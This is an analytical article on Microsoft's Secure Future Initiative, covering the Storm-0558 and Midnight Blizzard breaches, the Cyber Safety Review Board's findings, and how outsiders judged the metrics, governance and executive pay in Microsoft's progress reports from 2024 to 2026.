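# Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative: the progress reports under Charlie Bell and how outsiders judged them

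## What are the Secure Future Initiative reports, and why did Microsoft publish them?

The Secure Future Initiative (SFI) is Microsoft's company-wide programme to improve the security of its own systems and the products it sells. Microsoft describes it as a multiyear effort covering how the company designs, builds, tests and operates its products and services. Microsoft announced it in November 2023, and Charlie Bell, its executive vice president for security, led it until February 2026. Since September 2024 Microsoft has published progress reports, which it writes itself. The programme responds to two break-ins by state-backed hackers, one Chinese and one Russian, and to a US government review that blamed Microsoft for the Chinese break-in.

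### The stolen signing key

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the fullest public account of the Chinese operation. The Board (CSRB) was a panel of government and private-sector members that studied major cyber incidents for the US Department of Homeland Security. Storm-0558 is Microsoft's name for the hacking group, which the Board describes as an espionage actor affiliated with the People's Republic of China.

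When a person logs in to a Microsoft service, the company's identity system issues a token, a digital pass that proves the login took place. The system signs each token with a secret key, and the mail server checks the signature before it opens the mailbox. Anyone who holds the key can forge a token for any user it covers, without a password. Storm-0558 had obtained one of these keys, which Microsoft had created in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts and had intended to retire in March 2021.

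The key still worked in 2023 because Microsoft had stopped replacing its consumer keys entirely after a major cloud outage in 2021 linked to its manual replacement process. It had already automated the process for business keys. Microsoft also had no alarm to warn staff that an active key was getting old. A separate mistake let the consumer key open business mailboxes. At customers' request, Microsoft had provided one shared online location where software could look up the valid keys of both systems, but it did not adequately update the code libraries that tell the two kinds of key apart. Together, these failures gave Storm-0558 access to essentially any account in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

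In May and June 2023 the group read mail at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts. Its targets included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the US ambassador to China, R. Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. State Department analysts, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion, using an alert rule they had written themselves and nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule relied on a log of mailbox access that Microsoft sold only with a premium licence. The Commerce Department did not have that licence, so Microsoft had no earlier logs of that kind to give it.

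Microsoft has never established how the group got the key. It investigated 46 hypotheses, and in September 2023 it said in a blog post that the key had most probably left its protected environment in a crash dump, the file a computer saves when a system fails. The company soon realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but it did not correct the post until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board.

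### The launch and the second break-in

Microsoft launched SFI on 2 November 2023, almost three months after the Secretary of Homeland Security had announced the Board's review. In *A new world of security* (2023), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave the programme three pillars: cyber defence based on AI, better software engineering, and advocacy for international norms that protect civilians from cyberattack. He presented it as an answer to the growing speed, scale and sophistication of attacks in general, and mentioned the summer's intrusion only in passing, as activity against cloud services "including at Microsoft".

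The engineering plans match Storm-0558 more closely than that framing suggests. In an internal email that Microsoft published the same day, Bell and his fellow executives Rajesh Jha and Scott Guthrie told staff that the company was moving its signing keys into hardware security modules, devices that store and use a key without letting anyone copy it out. The keys would be replaced automatically and often, and no one would be able to access them. The executives also planned to halve the time Microsoft took to deal with cloud vulnerabilities.

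Within weeks of the launch, Russian hackers were inside Microsoft's corporate email. Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard, and the US and UK governments identify it as Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) describes how the hackers got in. In late November 2023 they used a password spray, trying a few likely passwords against many accounts. To avoid notice, they made few attempts and sent their traffic through home internet connections. They guessed the password to an account in an old test tenant. (A tenant is an organisation's separate space in Microsoft's cloud, with its own users and settings, and Microsoft itself has many.) The account lacked multifactor authentication (MFA), which requires a second check besides the password.

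Through a test account that should not have led to anything important, the hackers found an old test application with elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment. They created more applications and used the old one to grant the new ones a role that gives access to mailboxes. Microsoft said its current policies would require multifactor authentication (MFA) on any such tenant set up today. That is a fair point about new systems, but the weakness was in an old one that nobody had brought up to standard.

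Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January 2024 and disclosed it a week later (Microsoft, 2024). The hackers had taken emails and attachments from a small share of corporate accounts, including those of senior leaders and staff in the security and legal teams. The company had no evidence at that stage that they had accessed source code. In March, it reported that the group had used information from the stolen emails to reach some source code repositories and internal systems (Microsoft, 2024). The group was also trying to use passwords and other secrets from the emails, including some that customers had shared with Microsoft.

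### What the review board found

The Department of Homeland Security published the Cyber Safety Review Board's report on 2 April 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*. The Board concluded that the Storm-0558 intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul". Its reasons included a series of avoidable errors involving the key, Microsoft's failure to detect the theft on its own, and the fact that it left a known mistake in its public account for months. The Board also cited a 2021 incident in which Microsoft let an engineer from a newly acquired company connect a laptop that Storm-0558 had compromised. The review did not cover Midnight Blizzard, but the Board took it as a further sign that Microsoft had not corrected its priorities.

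Part of the Board's case rests on comparing Microsoft with its competitors. Google told the Board that it relies as far as possible on tokens recorded in a database when they are issued, so a forged token has no matching entry. Amazon's cloud division described signing each request with a key that authorises only that action, and Oracle described giving every customer a separate key pair. These are the competitors' accounts of their own defences, and the Board gives no sign of having audited them. The central criticism does not depend on these accounts, because it is that Microsoft had planned to retire the 2016 key and automate its consumer system but had done neither.

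Of the Board's 25 recommendations, Microsoft counts 16 as applying to it: four that the Board addressed to the company in particular and twelve for all cloud providers. The four ask Microsoft to:

- have its chief executive and directors focus on security culture, publish a reform plan "with specific timelines", and hold leaders at all levels to it;
- consider holding back new features until security has substantially improved;
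- take responsibility for its customers' security outcomes;
- stop charging extra for basic security logs.

The twelve are more technical and cover frequent automatic key replacement, isolated key storage, better checks on tokens, and logs good enough to show how a key was lost. Under them, providers would also correct factual errors promptly and disclose every cloud vulnerability, even those that require no action from customers.

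The Board knew of SFI and wanted Microsoft's chief executive and directors to oversee it directly. The Board's call for a public plan is probably the closest thing to an origin for the progress reports, since Microsoft had promised milestones in its November 2023 announcement but not regular public reports.

### Bell's promises and the six pillars

Bell was the executive who had to turn this into engineering work. A long-time executive at Amazon Web Services, he had joined Microsoft in September 2021 to head its security division, and his duties there included overseeing SFI, according to CRN's *Microsoft Hires Ex-Google Cloud President Hayete Gallot As New Security Chief*. On 3 May 2024 he gave what SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Overhauls Cybersecurity Strategy After Scathing CSRB Report* describes as his first public comments since the Board's findings. In that post, Microsoft's *Security above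 all else* (2024), Bell promised to put security ahead of all other product features and reorganised the programme around six pillars:

1. **Identities and secrets:** signing keys, passwords and other credentials.
2. **Tenants and production systems:** Microsoft's own cloud spaces, and the barriers between them.
3. **Networks:** isolation and monitoring of the networks that run live services.
4. **Engineering systems:** source code and the tools that build and release software.
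5. **Threat detection:** inventories, security logs and automatic alerts.
6. **Response and remediation:** faster fixes for vulnerabilities and clearer public notice of them.

The list omits two of the three original pillars, international norms and AI-based defence. The programme had shifted its focus to Microsoft's own security, and some of its goals clearly address the two breaches. The goal of protecting signing keys and replacing them automatically addresses the Storm-0558 breach. Two other goals address the Midnight Blizzard breach. One is to use phishing-resistant MFA (a login method, such as a passkey, that a fake website cannot capture and reuse) on every user account, and the other is to remove every path an intruder could use to move from one tenant to another.

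Bell set many of the goals at 100%, covering all user accounts, all production networks, and the retention of all security logs for at least two years. He gave no dates for them, although the Board had asked for specific timelines. Without deadlines, outsiders can see how far Microsoft has come on a goal but not whether it is late. Bell also said that part of senior leaders' pay would depend on meeting security plans, that new deputy security chiefs would work alongside the engineering teams, and that the directors would review progress every quarter.

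### Smith before Congress

On 13 June 2024 Smith testified before the House Committee on Homeland Security, whose chairman, Mark Green, entered the Board's report into the record. The published transcript, *A Cascade of Security Failures* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025), records Smith accepting responsibility for "each and every finding" and apologising to those affected. He said Microsoft had built all 16 applicable recommendations into SFI, along with 18 further objectives of its own. He also said, more plainly than he had at the launch, that Microsoft had started SFI to apply what it was learning from Storm-0558. The day before the hearing, the company's directors had tied a third of the individual-performance element of top executives' bonuses to cybersecurity.

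Smith's acceptance looked less complete under questioning. Clay Higgins of Louisiana asked why Microsoft had taken six months to correct its blog post. Smith answered that his team believed the change would not have given anyone information they could act on, and Higgins said he did not accept that answer. Smith then conceded to another member, Eric Swalwell, that Microsoft should have updated the post again.

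Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, pointed out that the State Department had found the intrusion. "That's the way it should work," Smith replied, saying that no single organisation can see everything. Thompson reminded him that the government pays Microsoft to find such culprits. Smith's point about shared detection is reasonable, but it doesn't fit well with his opening statement, because the Board had cited Microsoft's failure to detect the theft on its own as one reason for calling its security culture inadequate.

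Thompson also doubted the company's candour, so the progress reports had a sceptical audience before the first one appeared. He cited a ProPublica article, published that morning, about an employee who had warned Microsoft's leaders of a flaw that Russian hackers later used in the SolarWinds attack of 2020.

### The reports, and Bell's move

Microsoft has published four full reports:

- **September 2024.** Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2024) announced the first SFI progress report, with updates on each of the six pillars. After the 100% goals of May, the company now wrote that "consistent progress is more important than 'perfection'".
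- **April 2025.** By this point Microsoft had divided the work into 28 objectives, as Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025) noted.
- **November 2025.** Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) introduced this edition on 10 November. The company also matched its work to the Cybersecurity Framework of NIST, the US standards institute, so that customers could follow it in familiar terms.
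- **July 2026.** Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) followed on 10 July. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) opens with the use of AI by both attackers and defenders.

Microsoft calls its *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) the third, which makes the April 2025 report the second. Petri's *Microsoft Reinforces Cybersecurity Commitment in Latest Secure Future Initiative Report* uses the same count. But Microsoft also issued an SFI update in November 2024, containing best practices and guidance for customers, and including it makes the April 2025 report the third.

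Bell was in charge for the first three reports. On 4 February 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Bell would move to a new role focused on engineering quality. In *Updates in two of our core priorities*, Nadella told employees that he and Bell had been planning the change "for some time", because Bell wanted to stop running an organisation and work as an individual engineer. Nadella credited him with helping to rally the company behind SFI.

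Hayete Gallot replaced Bell as executive vice president for security. CRN reported that she came from Google Cloud, where she had spent less than a year as president of customer experience, after nearly 16 years at Microsoft in engineering and sales roles. The July 2026 report came out five months into her tenure and gives a later account of work that had mostly begun under Bell.

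## What security results did the reports claim?

The four reports contain dozens of figures that Microsoft calculates itself, mostly percentages of work completed or counts of things removed. *Operationalizing security*, a Microsoft article about the November 2025 report, says the company's metrics undergo "serious validation and verification before publication", but presents this as an internal process and names no outside auditor.

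The table tracks six of the measures. A dash means Microsoft gave no figure in the September 2024 report or in its web summaries of the later reports.

| Measure | September 2024 | April 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login tokens checked with standard code | 73% | 90% | 94% | – |
| Phishing-resistant MFA | – | 92% of employee accounts | 99.6% of employees and devices | 99.97% of user/device pairs |
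| Unused tenants removed | 5.75 million | 6.3 million in total | 560,000 more | – |
| Unused apps removed | 730,000 | – | 83,000 more | 1.4 million |
| Credentials confined to their own tenant or environment | – | about 94% | about 98% | 98.7% |
| Cloud vulnerabilities fixed within the target time | – | 73% | 72% | – |

Microsoft changed what it counted in several of these rows from one report to the next, so a higher number does not always mean an improvement of the same size.

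### Signing keys and tokens

SFI has a measure against each of the three failures behind the Storm-0558 attack: attackers stole a key, the key still worked long after its planned retirement, and business mail servers accepted it.

Microsoft's *September 2024 progress report* (2024) lists two protections for its token-signing keys as complete in its public and US government clouds, for both consumer accounts and Entra ID, the system that handles logins for business customers. The first is keeping the keys in hardware security modules (HSMs), which sign tokens internally, so a hacker who copies a server's files or memory doesn't get the key. The second is replacing the keys automatically, which limits how long a stolen key stays useful. Because this needs no staff, Microsoft also has less reason to suspend key replacement after an outage, as it did in 2021. The report says the company also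 restricted access to crash dumps from its live systems and set up alerts that page staff about any interaction with the key systems.

The third measure is a standard library, a shared piece of code that every application uses to check tokens. One of its checks is whether the right kind of key signed the token, which Microsoft's mail software failed to verify correctly in 2023. Teams that write their own version of this code can introduce their own mistakes. Microsoft reported that the library handled 73% of Entra ID tokens for its own apps in September 2024, 90% in April 2025 and more than 94% in November 2025. In November it also said it had widened its measurement of library use to include consumer accounts and internal platform systems.

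This percentage is a share of tokens, so busy applications dominate it. A little-used app with faulty checking code would barely change it but could still accept a forged token. Microsoft is also working on checking tokens against stored records, the kind of defence Google had described to the review board. By November 2025 it reported that these checks had "high coverage for critical tokens", but it gave no number.

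Even with an HSM, a hacker who takes over the server that requests signatures could get forged tokens signed without seeing the key. In April 2025 Microsoft said it had moved the signing service for consumer accounts to confidential virtual machines, which keep data encrypted in memory while they work, and was moving Entra ID's. By November it had moved about 95% of Entra ID's signing machines. The company said these changes help against the methods it suspects Storm-0558 used. But Microsoft never found out how the group got the key, so it cannot show that it has blocked the method the group actually used. TechTarget's *Microsoft SFI progress report elicits cautious optimism* said of the first report that it remained to be seen whether the improvements alone would prevent a repeat.

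On 14 July 2025, an outside researcher, Dirk-jan Mollema, told Microsoft about a flaw in Entra ID that could have let an attacker take over any organisation's tenant. ITPro's *A terrifying Microsoft flaw could've allowed hackers to compromise* quotes him calling it "the most impactful Entra ID vulnerability that I will probably ever find", and found no sign that anyone had exploited it. According to The Stack, the flaw stemmed from undocumented internal tokens that customers' security policies did not govern. Microsoft had already put 90% of its apps' tokens through the standard library when Mollema found the flaw. HSMs would not have prevented an attack either, because it did not require a stolen signing key. Microsoft fixed the flaw by 17 July and published a brief notice on 4 September, and Tom Gallagher of its Security Response Center said the company appreciated Mollema's work. Mollema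 disclosed the details on 17 September. Practical 365, a site for people who run Microsoft 365, credited Microsoft with moving quickly and thought the timetable reasonable.

In August 2026, a month after the fourth report, Microsoft disclosed a different Entra ID flaw, rated 10 out of 10 for severity. Microsoft said attackers had exploited it, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Patches Severe Entra ID Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Allowing Remote Code Execution* (2026). Jones's *Microsoft discloses maximum severity flaw in Entra ID* (2026) reports that the company had fully mitigated the flaw and that customers did not need to act.

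### Phishing-resistant logins

By September 2024 Microsoft required phishing-resistant logins throughout its production environment, the systems that run its live services. When TechTarget asked what qualified, a spokesperson listed passkeys, biometrics and MFA. A passkey resists phishing because the user's device ties its response to the genuine site's address. Including MFA made the answer loose, since a fake login page can capture some forms of it, such as texted codes.

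Progress on the accounts that employees use for everyday work came later, and Microsoft changed the unit each time. It reported protecting 92% of employee productivity accounts in April 2025, 99.6% of employees and devices that November, and 99.97% of user/device pairs in July 2026. If someone signs in from a laptop and a phone and only the phone lacks protection, a count of accounts could record one unprotected account, while a count of pairs would record one protected pair and one unprotected pair. The improvement is probably real, because a new unit alone could hardly shrink the unprotected share from 8% to 0.03%, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the rise comes from the change of unit.

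For April 2025, Microsoft's own summary reports that phishing-resistant MFA protected 92% of employee productivity accounts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Reports 92% Adoption Rate for Phishing-Resistant MFA Among Corporate Users* gives the same figure, as does Paul Robichaux, who reviewed the full 28-page report for Practical 365. CSO Online's *Microsoft SFI update* gives 82%, which is most likely a slip.

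Robichaux pointed out that the term "employee productivity accounts" excludes service accounts, which software uses, and accounts for automated systems. This matters because Midnight Blizzard got in through a test account in an old tenant, and a count of employees' everyday accounts might never have included that account.

### Secrets in code

Programmers sometimes write a password or access key directly into source code so that one program can log in to another. Anyone who can read the code can then log in too. Fixing this requires cancelling or replacing the password or key as well as deleting it from the code, because older copies of the code still contain it and it would otherwise still work.

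In November 2025 Microsoft claimed "99.5% detection and remediation of live secrets in code", where a "live" secret is one that still grants access. Read literally, this covers both finding secrets and fixing them. But in its technical documentation, Microsoft described the same result as coverage of about 99.5% of *detected* sensitive data in code or configuration files. The second version is easier to believe, because a company can count the secrets its scanners found and how many of those it has dealt with, but it cannot count the ones the scanners missed.

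Microsoft has also tried to stop new secrets from appearing. By September 2024 it was blocking programmers from adding them to its code and had begun to restrict the sharing of passwords and keys in its everyday work systems. The second measure is more relevant to the Midnight Blizzard attack, in which the hackers took secrets from emails. A more lasting remedy is to let the cloud platform manage a program's credentials, so that nobody has to handle a password. In April 2025 Microsoft said it had restricted 4.4 million of these managed identities to specific network locations, which makes a stolen one harder to use elsewhere.

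### Old tenants and apps

Every tenant has accounts that attackers can try to log in to, and every app may hold permissions they can exploit. Midnight Blizzard used both. Deleting unused tenants and apps removes these openings with little effect on the business. Security specialists call this shrinking the attack surface.

Microsoft had removed 5.75 million tenants by September 2024 and 6.3 million by April 2025. In November it reported removing "an additional 560,000" but gave no new total, which would be about 6.9 million if it was counting from April. It had also set up a system that gives new test tenants secure settings and a limited life, which may matter more in the long run than the clean-up. Microsoft says in *Operationalizing security* that clearing out old tenants is difficult and that keeping the same risks from returning is harder.

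The removals are a poor measure of the remaining risk. Millions of the deleted tenants may have been empty, while one remaining tenant with a powerful app could be enough for an intruder. To judge the risk, an outsider would need to know how many unused tenants and apps are left and what they can access, but Microsoft's summaries include neither.

In September 2024 Microsoft said it had completed a full round of checks on the apps in all its production and productivity tenants and had eliminated 730,000 unused ones. It had retired 83,000 more by November 2025, and in July 2026 it put the number of unused apps removed at 1.4 million. If that is a running total, Microsoft removed more than half a million apps after the first full round, so either that round missed many of them or unused apps build up quickly.

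Two less prominent figures relate more directly to what Midnight Blizzard did. Microsoft isolates credentials so that one found in one tenant or environment cannot open another, and its measure of this isolation rose from about 94% in April 2025 to 98.7% in July 2026. In November 2025, Microsoft called its programme to cut back apps with sweeping permissions 78% complete.

### Networks and software production

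Microsoft quickly listed its equipment but has been slower to isolate it. By September 2024, its central inventory held more than 99% of the physical assets on its production network. In November 2025, only about 500,000 cloud resources were behind an enforced network perimeter, which blocks unapproved traffic. Another 1.1 million were in "learning mode", which observes traffic before any blocking begins. Microsoft had tagged just 21% of its own internet addresses for finer separation. By July 2026, it had revoked public access to more than 732,000 resources.

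Microsoft wants teams to build and release code through centrally governed templates, so that one team's careless setup does not give attackers a way in. The templates covered 85% of build pipelines for the commercial cloud in September 2024. By November 2025 they covered nearly all production build pipelines and 94% of release pipelines. Microsoft also requires proof that a person is present when code changes. This check protected 81% of production code branches in April 2025 and nearly all production code changes by November.

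In November 2025, Microsoft said that the network isolation that blocks direct access to public software collections was about 89% complete. In July 2026, it said that its defaults stopped 83% of pipelines from reaching unapproved package sources. The descriptions differ, so the lower figure may not be a decline, but the summaries don't include enough detail to check.

### Detecting attacks and fixing vulnerabilities

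Microsoft had more than 250 active detections (automatic rules for spotting an attack) in November 2025 and more than 350 in July 2026. These counts don't measure how many real attacks the rules would catch. Detection also depends on good records, and the November results were weaker there, with just over 72% of services fully meeting the company's standard logging format. According to CSO Online, Microsoft had enforced Bell's two-year minimum for keeping logs on 99% of network devices and more than 95% of machines by April 2025.

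Microsoft reports how often it fixes cloud vulnerabilities within its shortened target time. The rate was 73% in April 2025 and 72% in November, so it missed the target in more than a quarter of cases. Over the same period it extended the programme to more products and less severe flaws, and said it had fixed more vulnerabilities overall, so a flat rate can still be progress. In the first report, Microsoft said the main reason for missed deadlines was delays in rolling out fixes to live systems.

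Microsoft used to give a vulnerability an entry in the public CVE catalogue only if customers had to act. In 2024 it began publishing entries for critical cloud flaws even when customers didn't have to act, as the review board wanted. Microsoft counted 1,096 entries between January and November 2025, of which 53 were for cloud flaws that required no customer action.

The July 2026 report also describes an AI system that looks for weaknesses in Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft says several AI agents examine a service's source code, login settings, network layout and behaviour while running. By combining this information, the system can find chains of small faults that together let an attacker in, even when reviewing the code alone might reveal nothing serious. It builds on an existing Microsoft tool, codenamed MDASH, that scans source code. Microsoft's engineers confirmed more than 90%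 of the findings, which suggests that the system raises few false alarms. The company's summary omits how many weaknesses the system found, how serious they were, and how many it missed.

### How Microsoft scores its objectives

Microsoft also grades its progress on the initiative's objectives. In April 2025 it said that five of the 28 were nearing completion and 11 had made significant progress. In November it reported that five were nearing completion and 12 had made significant progress. In July 2026 it said that three had reached their "target state", three were nearing completion and 12 had made significant progress.

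The number of objectives in the upper grades rose only from 16 in April 2025 to 17 in November and 18 in July 2026, though the leading objectives moved closer to completion. CSO Online reported that "significant progress" meant at least 66% done. By that measure, 12 of the 28 objectives fell short of 66% in April 2025.

Microsoft's summaries of the July 2026 report do not give the total number of objectives or name the three that had reached their target, so it is unclear whether there were still 28. The technical documentation for the November report lists 29 objectives, one more than the report itself, and says that objectives "might shift over time". If there were still 28 in July 2026, ten had yet to reach the "significant progress" grade.

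The objectives also differ greatly in size, but a simple count gives them equal weight. One is to complete an inventory of network devices. Another is to prepare login systems for quantum computers, which could eventually break today's encryption. In November 2025 that work was still in early planning, with some pilots. By July 2026 Microsoft was aiming to move critical products and services to quantum-safe encryption by 2029.

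The first report defined a standard as complete only at 100% adoption. Microsoft then added that "in many cases we will never achieve 100%" because the amount to be done changes as the work proceeds. This caveat is realistic for a company that keeps adding services and staff, but it fits poorly with the 100% goals that Bell had announced four months earlier. Microsoft's summary also does not define the newer term "target state", so it is unclear whether an objective at its target state in 2026 meets the 2024 definition.

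### The review board's recommendations

The September 2024 report ends with a table that matches Microsoft's work to the Cyber Safety Review Board's recommendations. It covers 17 of them, one more than Smith had counted before Congress in June, and Microsoft does not explain the difference. The company marked two as complete, both about its security culture. It marked 13 as in progress:

- one more on security culture;
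- two on cloud security practices, including the protection of signing keys;
- three on security logs;
- two on digital identity standards, for which it gave no specific update;
- four on openness about incidents and vulnerabilities;
- one on notifying victims.

For the remaining two, also about notifying victims, Microsoft wrote only that it was "eager to collaborate".

Microsoft graded its progress fairly cautiously. It had finished moving its main signing keys into HSMs and automating their replacement, but it left the recommendation on signing keys open because the same entry covered the standard library and the detection of forged tokens. It also left all three logging recommendations open, although it had stopped requiring a premium licence for some audit logs and doubled their free storage period to 180 days.

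Microsoft's web summaries of the three later reports do not mention the table, and the NIST comparison in the November 2025 report does not track what the Board asked for. Readers of the summaries therefore cannot tell how many of the 13 open recommendations Microsoft has since completed.

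## What changed in staffing and governance, and what did experts make of the first report?

The progress reports also describe changes to Microsoft's staffing, management and pay, which matter because the review board had blamed the company's security culture as well as its engineering. Culture is harder to measure than keys or tenants, and the figure Microsoft has repeated most often, 34,000 engineers, is hard to interpret.

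### The 34,000 engineers

In September 2024 Microsoft said its engineering teams had dedicated "the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers" to the highest-priority security tasks. This measures working time, so two engineers who each spend half their week on security count as one. The figure could therefore describe 34,000 people working full time on security or 68,000 working half time, and it does not mean that Microsoft hired anyone. Some coverage left out the word "equivalent", including The Register's *So how's Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative going?* (2024), which referred to "the 34,000 full-time engineers".

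In April 2025 Microsoft added a duration to its staffing figure, saying it had dedicated the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months since the programme began. That is 374,000 engineer-months, or about 31,000 engineer-years. It is unclear why Microsoft used 11 months, since SFI was by then more than 17 months old. Eleven months is roughly the time between the launch and the first report, so Microsoft may have reused its September figure without counting later work. If the total covers the whole period to April 2025, the average was about 21,000 full-time engineers.

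The September 2024 report also mentions a workforce of "more than 100,000 engineers, PMs [product managers], and designers". The 34,000 would be at most about a third of that group, which is still a large share for one programme.

In November 2025 Microsoft raised the number of engineers to 35,000 and described them as working full time "on security", a broader description than the highest-priority tasks of the first report. Microsoft's *Advancing security with Windows and Surface* (2025), posted on its Windows blog the same day, still gave 34,000. The web summary of the July 2026 report has no engineer count.

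The count of hours measures effort rather than results, and Microsoft has not explained how it counted them or which tasks qualified. It also gives no baseline, so the figure does not show how much of the work was new. Microsoft's engineers have had to follow a secure development process since 2004 and would have done some of this work without SFI.

Microsoft calls SFI the largest cybersecurity engineering project in history, but it offers no figures for other projects to compare it with. The technology journalist Paul Thurrott rejected the claim in *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*. He pointed out that Microsoft had to halt development of its core software platforms in 2002 for Trustworthy Computing, a security drive that Bill Gates began with a memo to staff, but did not do so for SFI. His objection doesn't settle which effort was larger, since a much bigger company can put more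 engineers on security without stopping other work. It is better evidence of Microsoft's priorities. The review board had asked Microsoft to consider holding back new features, and Thurrott noted that the company was in a "mad rush to spread AI everywhere". He still thought Microsoft seemed sincere about improving.

### Who answers for security

Before SFI's governance changes of May 2024, Microsoft's chief information security officer (CISO) did not have a deputy in each engineering division. By September 2024, Microsoft had deputy CISOs for 13 areas. Some of these areas are products, such as Azure, Microsoft 365 and gaming, while others span products, such as identity, government customers and the threat landscape.

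Each deputy is accountable for security in one area. Those in engineering divisions report to their division, and those in company-wide security functions report to the CISO, Igor Tsyganskiy. (Thurrott wrote that they all report directly to Tsyganskiy, but only the second group does.) A deputy inside a division should know its products well and have some influence over its plans. But the deputy's superiors also have to ship those products, and Microsoft does not say what happens when security and shipping conflict.

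The CISO and deputy CISOs form the Cybersecurity Governance Council, which is responsible for the company's overall cyber risk, defence and compliance. The council sets SFI's priorities with the programme's engineering leaders. It reports on risk and compliance to the CISO, who passes this on to the senior leadership team and the board of directors. Senior leaders review SFI every week, and the board receives an update every quarter.

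Microsoft has since extended the structure. In April 2025 it said that all 14 deputies had completed an inventory of the risks in their areas and ranked them, which gave the company a shared view of where it was most exposed. It had appointed a deputy for business applications and combined responsibility for Microsoft 365 with that for Experiences and Devices. Those two changes would leave the total at 13, so there was probably another that the summary omits. In November 2025 Microsoft added three functions:

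- supply chain and third parties;
- business functions, marketing and finance;
- compliance with EU cybersecurity law.

The July 2026 summary adds that Microsoft keeps a central risk register.

This is a clear chain of responsibility on paper, and it partly meets the review board's call for direct oversight by Microsoft's chief executive and directors. Outsiders cannot tell how well it works, because Microsoft has not published the risk inventories or any example of the council delaying a product over what they contained.

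### Performance reviews and executive pay

Security has been a "Core Priority" in every Microsoft employee's performance review since the fiscal year that began in July 2024. Microsoft has not said how much weight managers give it, or how many people have gained or lost money because of it. Practical 365's *Practical Protection* says reviews and pay are "(supposed to be)" tied to security, and that it is hard to tell from outside whether SFI is working.

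More is public about how security affects top executives' pay. In the September 2024 report, Microsoft said only that senior leaders' pay now depended partly on security, and The Register complained in its subheading of "no word on exec pay". Microsoft gave the details in its proxy statements, which US companies send to shareholders before annual meetings. Its *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting* for 2024 set out a new bonus formula for fiscal 2025, under which security would determine 10% of the chief executive's target cash bonus and about 17% of the target for the other executives whose pay the company discloses.

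Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025) gives the first results. Satya Nadella's target bonus was $7.5 million, three times his $2.5 million salary. The board scored each operational category out of 200%, with 100% meaning on target. Each payment below is the target bonus multiplied by the category's weight and score.

| Part of Nadella's fiscal 2025 bonus | Weight | Score | Payment |
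|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue and operating income | 70% | 117% | $6.14 million |
| Security | 10% | 140% | $1.05 million |
| Product, customers and stakeholders | 10% | 160% | $1.20 million |
| Culture | 10% | 155% | $1.16 million |

Security was his lowest score of the three operational categories, but it was still well above target and paid him $300,000 more than an on-target score would have. If the board had given him zero for security, he would have lost $1.05 million, or about 1% of his total pay for the year, which Windows Central (2025) put at $96.5 million. Most of that total was stock, and the business measures that determine his stock award all track revenue growth. As was already true before SFI, a serious breach could still cost him money by lowering Microsoft's share price.

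The proxy statement gives a threshold, a target and a maximum for revenue and operating income, but no numerical targets for security. For security, it lists the kinds of evidence the board may consider, including customer trust and the reduction of security risks. Its reasons for Nadella's 140% include progress across the six pillars and the 34,000 engineers, so a measure of effort helped to justify a bonus that was meant to reward security performance. Microsoft does not publish separate security scores for the other executives. Neither proxy statement details the pay of Charlie Bell, who ran the programme, because he was not among the executives covered.

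The clearest case of security reducing an executive's pay predates the formula. Nadella was due a cash bonus of $10.66 million for fiscal 2024, but he asked the board to reduce it to reflect his personal accountability for security, and he received $5.2 million. The cut of almost $5.5 million was more than three times the most he could earn under the new security category. Pringle (2024) reported in Fortune that his total pay still rose by more than 60% that year. It reached more than $79 million, including about $71.2 million in stock awards, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

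Microsoft's board did not cut the other executives' bonuses. Brad Smith, who had accepted responsibility before Congress for the review board's findings, received his full $3.6 million bonus, or 146% of target, partly for his role in developing SFI. Nadella's total pay fell to $90.6 million in fiscal 2026, but *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the fall to weaker Xbox revenue.

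### Training

Microsoft opened a Security Academy in July 2024 to offer staff training suited to their jobs. By April 2025, 50,000 employees had taken part, and 99% of all employees had completed two basic courses, Security Foundations and Trust Code. In November 2025 Microsoft reported that 95% had completed a newer course on attacks that use AI. Such high completion rates are expected for required training, and they measure only whether people finished the courses. Microsoft also said that engineers' sentiment about security had risen by nine points since February 2024, but its summaries don't include the survey questions or the scale.

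The April 2025 report went further and claimed effects on behaviour. According to CSO Online, early data suggested that staff who had finished the training were 50% less susceptible to phishing and reported attempts 20% more often. That would be a substantial effect, but the comparison as reported cannot establish that the training caused it, because careful employees may be more likely both to finish a course and to spot a fake email. If "the training" means the basic courses, the comparison is even less useful, because the 1% who had not completed them may have been mostly new starters or people on leave.

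CSO Online also says that the data came from "completed responses", without explaining who responded or to what. It gives no starting rate either, so a 50% reduction could mean a fall from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Microsoft could test the effect properly by training randomly chosen groups at different times and sending everyone the same simulated phishing emails between the training sessions.

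Microsoft also said that its internal hub for security content had contributed to a 25% reduction in incidents. But it was changing logins, networks and software tools over the same period, and any of these changes could also have reduced incidents. Better awareness of phishing would have done little against Midnight Blizzard, which got in by guessing a password.

### How experts received the first report

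TechTarget described reactions to the September 2024 report as cautiously optimistic. Kevin Beaumont, a security analyst, called it "a good security transformation start". Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, said it looked promising and was also interested in Microsoft's work on letting security products run outside the kernel, the core of Windows. A fault in the kernel can crash the whole machine, and a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike had caused a widespread outage that summer.

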